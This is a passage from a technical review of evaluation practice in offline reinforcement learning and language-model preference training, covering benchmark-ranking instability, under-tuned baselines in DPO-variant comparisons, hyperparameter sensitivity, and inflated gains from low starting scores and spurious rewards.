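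Omi and colleagues then drew 8,000 random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets and checked which algorithm won on each. The table shows how often a subset's winner differed from the full collection's on both measures.

| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different winner | 24.70% | 23.80% | 20.80% | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. These percentages probably understate the problem, because a subset of 25 contains almost half of the collection it is compared with, which guarantees some agreement. Subsets of entirely new datasets might disagree more often.

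Random subsets also don't reflect how researchers choose datasets. Among the 8,000 subsets, Omi and colleagues found one with 12 datasets on which ACT clearly won, one with 10 that favoured Decision Transformer and one with 12 that favoured BCQ. The original Decision Transformer paper also used 12 datasets for continuous control. A team that tries many datasets and reports only some of them could therefore make any of several methods look best, even if every score is correct.

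A different method can win without performing much better than the others. On JumpStart's 28 datasets from the standard MuJoCo simulations, which include the walking robots, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035. When the leading methods are this close, one unusual dataset can easily change which comes first.

Rankings also depend on who or what recorded the data. Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms separately on data from people, trained agents, scripted controllers, imitation policies, and planners combined with trained agents. The average tau between these rankings was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes, so rankings carry over especially poorly between data sources. The individual comparisons are unreliable because some groups are very small, with only four datasets from imitation policies and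 seven from people.

This is a problem for preference research, where many comparisons use four to nine walking datasets that all come from trained agents. Offline reinforcement learning in general has a similar bias. Jackson and colleagues point out that most of the methods they examined were originally tested only on D4RL's walking robots and robot hand.

The ranking of two algorithms can reverse from one large benchmark to another. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also tested soft actor-critic, an online algorithm with no mechanism for staying near the data. On the nine D4RL walking datasets, soft actor-critic scored a total of 91.1, compared with 717.9 for the improved CQL. On six tasks from RL Unplugged, another benchmark, soft actor-critic scored 3,089.7 and the improved CQL scored 2,076.6. The RL Unplugged data cover an agent's whole training process,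 so they contain far more varied behaviour.

### CQL after tuning

CQL is the main exception to the finding that tuning helps. It was one of the two weakest methods in JumpStart's continuous-control ranking, although it came third on Atari. Omi and colleagues also ran the original CQL code with its published settings on the same data, and it did about as well as their tuned version. They conclude that a simple implementation error is unlikely to explain CQL's poor results.

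CORL's results cast some doubt on JumpStart's low scores for CQL. On AntMaze's smallest maze, CQL scored 92.75 in CORL but 0.01 in JumpStart, meaning 1% of the average return in the data. The datasets and scales differ, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. JumpStart's search covered ten CQL settings, but not the number of layers in the value network, which Tarasov and colleagues had to raise to five for AntMaze. If both of Omi and colleagues' versions lacked something that CQL needs, both would fail. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also reports low scores for CQL, which reached a total of 89.0 on AntMaze after a careful search, compared with a published total of 303.6.

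Averaging the best quarter of settings also disadvantages fragile methods. On halfcheetah-simple, CQL scored 0.348 with a 95% interval of ±0.107. For an average of 50 settings, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.39, so some settings must have scored far above the average. That average is useful to someone who can try only a few settings, but it poorly estimates what CQL can achieve with its best ones. This probably has little effect on CQL's overall rank, since retraining with the 95th-percentile settings gave similar results across the collection.

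JumpStart is therefore good evidence that CQL is hard to use in continuous control, but weaker evidence that CQL's central idea doesn't work there.

### What JumpStart can't settle

Testing 200 policies for 100 episodes each takes 20,000 simulator episodes for a single algorithm and dataset. Users who have only recorded data can't run these tests, so JumpStart's scores show what the algorithms can achieve with almost unlimited testing. The new default settings are more relevant to these users because they require no tests on the target task.

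Because Minari's datasets differ from D4RL's, JumpStart's scores don't prove that any particular score in an older paper was too low. Omi and colleagues have released the trained policies, settings and code, so researchers who use Minari can retest the policies under new conditions instead of copying published scores.

The most important limitation for preference-based work is that none of the ten algorithms was trained with a reward learned from comparisons. All were trained on the recorded data with the benchmark's own rewards or no rewards. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) suggests that the source of the reward matters. It derives rewards from expert demonstrations and tunes ReBRAC's two imitation penalties separately for each kind of reward. With the same derived rewards, TD3+BC, which the paper describes as roughly an untuned and primitive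 ReBRAC, performed poorly. IQL's best JumpStart settings would thus be a better starting point for a preference paper than the library defaults, but they would still need tuning for the learned reward.

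## Controlled comparisons of preference methods for language models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO for training language models, usually reporting that the new method beats DPO. In a controlled comparison, one team trains all the methods with the same code, starting model and data, so no score comes from an older paper. A baseline can still be under-tuned, because a setting that suits one method may work badly for another.

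### The DPO loss and what SimPO changes

The older approach fits a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. We can therefore work backwards from a policy to its reward, which is $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share this constant, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss:

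$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}, \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred to $y_l$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, so $\Delta$ starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability towards $y_w$.

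Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. Then $\Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63, and training will keep pushing the two answers apart. At $\beta = 2$, the loss has fallen to 0.06, so the pair has little further influence on training.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ also affects the size of each update. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $-\beta/2$ at the start of training. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point but also weakens the updates that move it. In Kruzhilov's tests with plain gradient descent on a model with 4 billion parameters, the KL divergence reached 0.83 per token at $\beta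 = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, but hardly changed at the smallest values of $\beta$. The optimisers that most developers use rescale updates, which hides part of this effect. Two methods with the same $\beta$ and learning rate may therefore train at different speeds.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, is a typical variant. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

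SimPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the model, which saves memory. It divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens (words or word fragments), because a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one even if every token is equally likely. Its loss also includes a target margin $\gamma$ between the scores of the two answers.

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so it needs different settings from DPO. If two 100-token answers differ by 20 in total log-probability, they differ by only 0.2 per token, so $\beta$ has to be much larger to have a similar effect.

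SimPO is also sensitive to $\gamma$. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with $\beta = 2$ on pairs of similar quality. Its win rate was 3.2% at $\gamma = 6$ and 49.5% at $\gamma = 1$. On pairs that differed more in quality, with $\beta = 10$, the same change in $\gamma$ moved the win rate by about one percentage point. They conclude that SimPO typically requires searching over $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together.

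### From DPO against PPO to twenty variants

Early comparisons tested whether DPO could replace proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for training against a separate reward model. In 2024, Xu and colleagues (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*) and Ivison and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*) both found that PPO performed better. Ivison and colleagues also found that better preference data helped more than the choice of algorithm. Each study covered only two or three algorithms.

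In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms using 3,500 training runs, about 200 per algorithm, across different tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. They used only one model size, so they couldn't tell whether the ranking changes as models grow.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested eight algorithms on up to four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The simple baseline was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates good answers and ignores rejected ones. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that also learns from answers generated during training, solved 58.0% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5B, it did slightly worse than DPO and used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods. Li did not run SGRPO on the two larger models, so whether DPO or PPO works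 better at those sizes remains an open question.

In a separate experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5B model, with five seeds each. The training pairs consisted of the model's own answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The test used 1,319 other GSM8K problems. Here are seven of the 20 results.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
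|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 ± 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62 ± 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| IPO | 52.36 ± 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.0614 |
| KTO | 50.48 ± 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.6211 |
| DPO | 49.76 ± 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 ± 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.0204 |
| SimPO | 38.23 ± 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

After a correction for the number of tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss matter very little and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

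### What the Bonferroni correction does

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, so when there is no real difference, one test in 20 gives a false alarm. If none of the 19 variants differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$.

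The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. That matters because all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs.

The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. ORPO's p-value of 0.0134 would have been significant if the study had compared only ORPO with DPO. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points, but at the corrected threshold the interval widens to about −2 to 10. The results are therefore consistent with no difference, and also with a larger advantage than most papers on new methods report.

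Li greatly overestimates the power of five seeds, writing that they give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27, that would take about 80 seeds per method by the standard formula at the usual threshold, and about 150 at the corrected one. With five seeds, only a difference of more than five points would have had a good chance of passing.

The lack of a significant winner doesn't mean that the methods are equally good. Eleven of the 19 variants scored above DPO, five of them by more than two points. A sensible next step would be to retest ORPO and DPOP with many new seeds, which would require correcting for only two comparisons.

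Li found a bug that adds to the uncertainty. The training code ignored the seed when it ordered the data, so many supposedly different runs were identical. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs had the same final loss to the last digit. The test also involved no randomness, because the model always chose its most probable next token. Identical models should therefore have had identical scores, but the table gives every method a standard deviation of at least 0.6. It is unclear what this variation measures, so the p-values deserve little trust.

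Li repaired the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%, an average difference of 3.2 points. Three seeds are few, but this is better evidence than the 20-method table, and it suggests that the choice of loss can change scores by a few points even in this setting.

### Did SimPO run with unsuitable settings?

Li writes that the 20 methods used their published default settings. But the paper's list of hyperparameters gives SimPO $\beta = 0.1$, the same as DPO, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Other papers use a much larger $\beta$ for SimPO. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, chose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ after a search. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, took $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ from SimPO's official code.

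To reach SimPO's margin, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed that of the rejected answer by $\gamma/\beta$. The three choices therefore set very different targets:

| Settings | Required gap per token | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 5 | 148 |

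With the settings in the last row, the model can reach the margin only by making a typical token in the rejected answer less than 1% likely. SimPO then keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers, including their correct parts, when it would have stopped under other settings.

The list may be wrong, and the 20-method experiment may have used other values. However, SimPO scored 38.2% in that experiment and 38.7% in the retrained group, which suggests that the settings were the same. If so, its 11.5-point deficit is weak evidence of how SimPO performs with the settings its developers recommend.

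Li argues that tuning each variant is unlikely to change the conclusion, partly because even the top variant's very large standardised effect did not reach significance. But that effect narrowly missed a strict threshold, which is a reason to run more seeds. Two other variants also showed signs of trouble in training. SPPO's loss grew to 84 and CalDPO's to between 10 and 45, although both still scored above DPO.

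### A different ranking at 7B

On the 7B model, SimPO went from last place to first. Li trained this model with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a check on the 3B model, LoRA and full training gave similar scores, so LoRA probably did not cause the change in ranking.

The scoring method is a better explanation. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the prescribed format. Flexible scoring looks for a number in the response, whatever its format.

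| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls to fourth place at 7B and DPO comes first. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size. The evidence for that advice is weak because it depends on the scoring rule and because the 7B runs had the seed bug, so each score effectively comes from a single run. DPO's move from fourth place to first under flexible scoring is better evidence that size matters, since SFT also falls to last place under both rules.

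Format matters even more for the 3B model. Before training, it scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring. In Li's original run, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. Reporting only the strict scores would make this look like an improvement.

Even with perfect scoring, GSM8K would be a narrow test of preference learning, because it measures whether a model solves school mathematics problems, not whether it gives answers people prefer in conversation. The methods also differed much less on other tests. At 1.5B, five methods that were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and SimPO rose from last place to second. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the standard error of one score is about 0.6 points, so the ranking on MATH is mostly noise. On three tests of general reasoning,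 training with any of the methods changed the average score by at most 0.3 points.

These small differences don't show that the choice of loss is unimportant in general. All the methods used GSM8K problems for training, and none improved general reasoning, so there were no gains to compare on the general reasoning tests. As Li notes, human preference data might produce a different ranking.

### How much DPO's own settings matter

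*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) studies only DPO, and shows how much a baseline can depend on its settings. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with different combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and tested them on eleven benchmarks. Four of these use another language model to judge the quality of chat answers, which introduces that judge's biases.

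One of the chat benchmarks gives Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If one model's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the probability that it wins a comparison is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

On the 4B model, the best and worst of 16 combinations of settings were about 295 points apart. This gives $P = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.7375}) \approx 0.845$, so the best version would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on its starting model by 176 points, which gives $P = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.44}) \approx 0.734$. The choice of settings therefore made a larger difference than using DPO.

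The worst combinations left the model worse than it started. If the 176 points refer to the best combination, as seems likely, the worst was about 119 points below the starting model and would lose to it in two out of three comparisons. A paper whose DPO baseline used these settings could report a large gain for a new method even if that method did not improve the starting model.

None of the 16 combinations was extreme. The learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.000008 and $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.08, so each varied only by a factor of eight. The 295-point gap is probably somewhat inflated, because each combination had only one training seed and picking the best and worst of several noisy scores exaggerates the difference. But the noise would have to be very large to explain most of the gap.

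### Why settings don't transfer

Mahadik and colleagues tested whether good settings found on a small model can be reused on a larger one, using nine combinations that they had tried on every model. On the chat benchmarks, settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a larger one. Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. The combinations ranked similarly on the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a correlation of 0.70, and they also ranked similarly across the three larger models.

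They also measured regret, which is 0 for the best combination in a set and 1 for the worst. The best settings for the 1.7B model over all eleven benchmarks had a regret of 1 when used on the 4B model, the next larger model in the same family.

Settings also transferred poorly between datasets. The first row below gives the regret when Mahadik and colleagues chose settings on the Dolci preference dataset and used them on another, UltraFeedback. The second row gives the correlation between the ranking after 30% of training on Dolci and the final ranking.

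| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret on the new dataset | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early ranking against final ranking | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The two largest models got the worst of the nine combinations. The second row is more encouraging because it means a team can try many settings briefly and finish only the promising runs. On the 4B model, choosing after 30% of training identified the combination that was best at the end.

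The loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to which combination would do best on the chat benchmarks. Picking the combination with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62, and on the 0.6B model it meant picking the worst one. A team therefore has to test the trained models on the kind of task it cares about. The choice of test also matters, since the best learning rate for the 4B model was 0.0000004 on the chat benchmarks but five times as high on the others.

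The 18 DPO runs on the 4B model took 1,787 hours of GPU time, or about 99 hours each. Running the same search for ten competing methods would take almost 18,000 hours. Mahadik and colleagues tuned only DPO, so their results don't show whether any variant would beat it after an equal search, but they do show that a comparison with DPO at one fixed setting can't answer that question.

### How recent papers set their baselines

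Some papers use baselines that other researchers trained. For *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) downloaded most of their baselines from the SimPO project's released models and tested them again. This is safer than copying scores because it applies the same test and judge to every model. But the SimPO team chose the settings for those baselines, and the new method, MixDPO, is the only one whose developers could adjust it for this comparison.

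Dutulescu and colleagues trained their baselines themselves with settings mostly from the original papers or official code. They made some changes when a setting failed. SimPO learned nothing at its official learning rate, for example, so they doubled it. IPO's original paper gives no recipe for language models, so they gave its main setting, $\tau$, the same value as DPO's $\beta$, 0.1. IPO's loss is

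$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

This loss pulls the gap $\Delta$ towards a fixed target, which is 5 at $\tau = 0.1$. The search by Yang and colleagues selected $\tau = 2$, which makes the target 0.25. The same parameter value can have very different effects in different losses.

DPO penalises the whole rejected answer, even if most of it is correct. The new method, GAW-PO, estimates which tokens in that answer also support the preferred one and penalises them less. It averaged 41.99 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO.

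GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points is weak evidence for the method because Dutulescu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.00001 but trained DPO with a rate of 0.000002. They also ran both methods at the higher rate with seven values of $\beta$. The two performed similarly at large values such as 0.1, and DPO did best at about 0.02. The main table therefore compares GAW-PO with a version of DPO that they could have improved using the results of their own search.

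The search also gives better evidence for GAW-PO. At $\beta = 0.002$, where DPO lost almost all its ability, GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than DPO at any value of $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ alone improved GAW-PO by 5.8 points, six times its lead in the main table.

Giving every rejected token the same average weight, instead of GAW-PO's separate weights, lowered the average score to 45.73. Choosing which tokens to penalize less therefore added 2.1 points, and most of the protection came from weakening the penalty overall. More than half of the 2.1 points came from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+.

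Yang and colleagues put more effort into tuning their baselines. They searched the ranges given in the SimPO paper and in the papers that introduced the other methods, and kept the settings that did best on separate validation data. With a 7B Mistral model, their own method, RoPO, won 11.4% of length-adjusted comparisons against GPT-4, while the best baseline won 11.2%, SimPO 10.6% and DPO 9.7%. The search seems to have left out the learning rate, though. The paper lists a single rate, 0.000001, for the baselines that train all the weights, while RoPO, which trains far fewer, used 0.001.

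| Study | Source of the baselines' settings | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (MixDPO) | Mostly released models, not retrained | As released | As released |
| Li | Shared values, according to the list of settings | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
| Dutulescu and colleagues (GAW-PO) | Original papers and code, with some changes | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$ |
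| Yang and colleagues (RoPO) | Search on validation data | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ |

Three of the four studies used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. In experiments on Dolci, Mahadik and colleagues found that 0.01 was the best value over all benchmarks for every model size. It was also the lowest value they tried on every model. Dutulescu and colleagues trained on a filtered version of Dolci, so their DPO baseline probably needed a lower $\beta$ too. But the best value depends on the data and the learning rate, and 0.1 may have been right for Yang and colleagues, who trained on UltraFeedback.

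### Why the loss and the data can matter

There are theoretical reasons to expect the choice of loss to affect results. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025), Agarwal, Dann and Marinov analyse DPO, IPO and related methods together and argue that the trained model's quality depends on both the loss and how well the data cover the possible answers.

The choice of loss can matter because DPO and IPO differ in how reliably they correct errors in $\Delta$. A loss corrects these errors reliably only where it is curved, since a nearly flat loss barely changes when $\Delta$ is wrong. IPO's curvature is 2 everywhere. DPO's is $\beta^2 \sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $0.25\beta^2$ at $\beta\Delta = 0$ but only about $0.0066\beta^2$ at $\beta\Delta = 5$, or 38 times less. Once two answers are widely separated, DPO's loss does little to keep the gap at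 the right size, while IPO's loss reduces the gap if it overshoots the target. This can help if the target is right but hurt if it is wrong, so IPO's performance depends on $\tau$, which sets the target.

Coverage matters because DPO sees only the answers in its pairs. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and the data contain only the comparison "A is better than B". The model starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Here are two possible results of training:

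| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| First result | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second result | 6% | 2% | 92% |

In both results, A is three times as likely as B, so $\Delta = \ln 3$ and the DPO loss is the same. But the second model almost always gives answer C, which no labeller has judged. This is an extreme case of a problem that occurs in practice. Pang and colleagues describe how DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, especially when the two are similar, and the lost probability has to go to other answers.

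Comparing C with either of the other answers would distinguish the two results. A loss that also rewards the model for making A likely, as plain imitation does, would distinguish them too. MixDPO uses imitation for this reason when the two answers in a pair are similar in quality. Different losses may lead to similar models if the pairs have good coverage, but the choice of loss can determine where the unjudged probability goes when coverage is poor. The pairs in Li's experiment came from the model's own answers, so they probably covered what it was likely to write. The same 20 losses could differ more on pairs written by other models.

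## Starting scores, random rewards and biased judges in language-model studies

Papers on training language models usually report how much training improved a model. That figure can mislead even if the researchers tuned every competing method well, because it depends on how they tested the model before training and what the test rewards.

The risks differ between reasoning training and preference training. In reasoning training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and a program rewards correct answers. Preference training usually has no single right answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes its target as "a spectrum of human preferences". Preference papers therefore often rely on a judge, who may be biased.

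### Untrained models that score too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning against scores for the same models from official releases and standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so much lower that the size of the improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the official release or standardised test.

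Many of the corrected scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the same hardware and software with settings suited to each model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the seven papers. The table compares the two papers' scores for untrained Qwen models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

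| Untrained model | Shao and colleagues (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The first three models score 15 to 23 points higher in the standardised test. Both scores in the last row may be too low. When Shao and colleagues made the model in that row begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 13.0% without any training.

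Much of the gap comes from the prompt, the text that surrounds each problem. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts and recorded how many responses contained an answer the scoring program could read. If unreadable answers count as wrong, we can calculate how often the readable ones were correct.

| Prompt | Correct (%) | Readable (%) | Correct among readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
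| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66.2 |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

Switching from the default prompt to the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues adds 12 points, mostly because more answers are readable. But format can't explain all the differences in the table, since the best prompt was a passage of lorem ipsum placeholder text. Shao and colleagues found that such text doesn't always help, so this prompt's 68.8% may partly reflect a lucky choice.

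Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can also lower a starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template made Qwen base models much worse at MATH-500, because they had never seen it in training. Reinforcement learning then teaches the models to use the template, and the higher score looks like better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models already trained to follow instructions, by contrast, do worse without a template.

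Strict format rules can also make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. In Li's experiments, the untrained 1.5B model scored 31.2% under strict scoring, about three times as much as the 3B model, whose answers were often in the wrong format.

### How sampling settings change a score

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. The temperature controls how random the choice is, and a setting called top-p excludes the least likely words. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied these settings for nine models, scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. Running the same test on different computers changed one model's score by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

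The limit on answer length also affects scores, because a model that runs out of space before giving its answer gets no credit. In the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, this limit ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A trained model could therefore seem better than its starting model just because it was tested with a higher limit.

On a 30-problem test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs with different seeds on such small sets. These seeds change the answers that one trained model gives, so they don't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

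Some reported gains disappeared under the standardised conditions. The OpenRS models, trained from a small model called R1-Distill, had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new test on AIME 2024, R1-Distill scored 28.7% and the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill, scored 37.0%. Its lead of 8.3 points over R1-Distill is about three standard errors, and it led by 8.0 points on AIME 2025.

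Reinforcement learning improved scores more for models without earlier instruction training. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the original model. These gains didn't carry over to the newer problems in AIME 2025, where the model with the highest MATH-500 score got 8.8%, almost the same as the original model's 8.7%.

### What the correction does to the reported gains

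Chandak and colleagues compared scores from different tests, so their argument has the same weakness as any copied baseline. They didn't run the trained models under the better conditions, which might have raised their scores too. Prabhu, one of the three, also worked on the standardised test, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

The full version of *Spurious Rewards* partly answers this objection. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of the five prompts, and three of them, including the default, led to similar final scores. A prompt that raised the starting score therefore reduced the gain from training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team maintains that the paper's results are robust across prompts. The post defends the finding that strange rewards can help, but the size of the effect still depends heavily on the prompt.

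### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58.

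The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards:

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Final score (%) | Final score minus 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

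The last column uses the untrained model's score from Hochlehnert and colleagues. It mixes two tests, so it only roughly shows the gains measured from a fairer starting point. Rewarding the right format took the model to 63.2%, the same score the untrained model reached with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. Random rewards still seem to have helped, but by much less than 21 points.

The effect depended strongly on the model. Shao and colleagues tested ten models from three families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Researchers who test a new reward only on Qwen could therefore mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a good method.

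Shao and colleagues found that two published methods that use little or no information about correct answers also worked well on Qwen models but seldom elsewhere. However, they under-tuned one of these baselines, a method that trains on a single problem, by leaving out a term that its developers had used. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the developers' released model scored 71.2%. Unsuitable settings may therefore partly explain the methods' failures on Llama and OLMo.

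### How random rewards can change a model

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%$$

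This is 10 points above the starting score, about half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by making the untrained model begin with the sentence about Python, and it scored 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so more code helps only models that use it well.

Code is only part of the explanation. When the team withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores. They suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the model still got credit for mostly sound reasoning.

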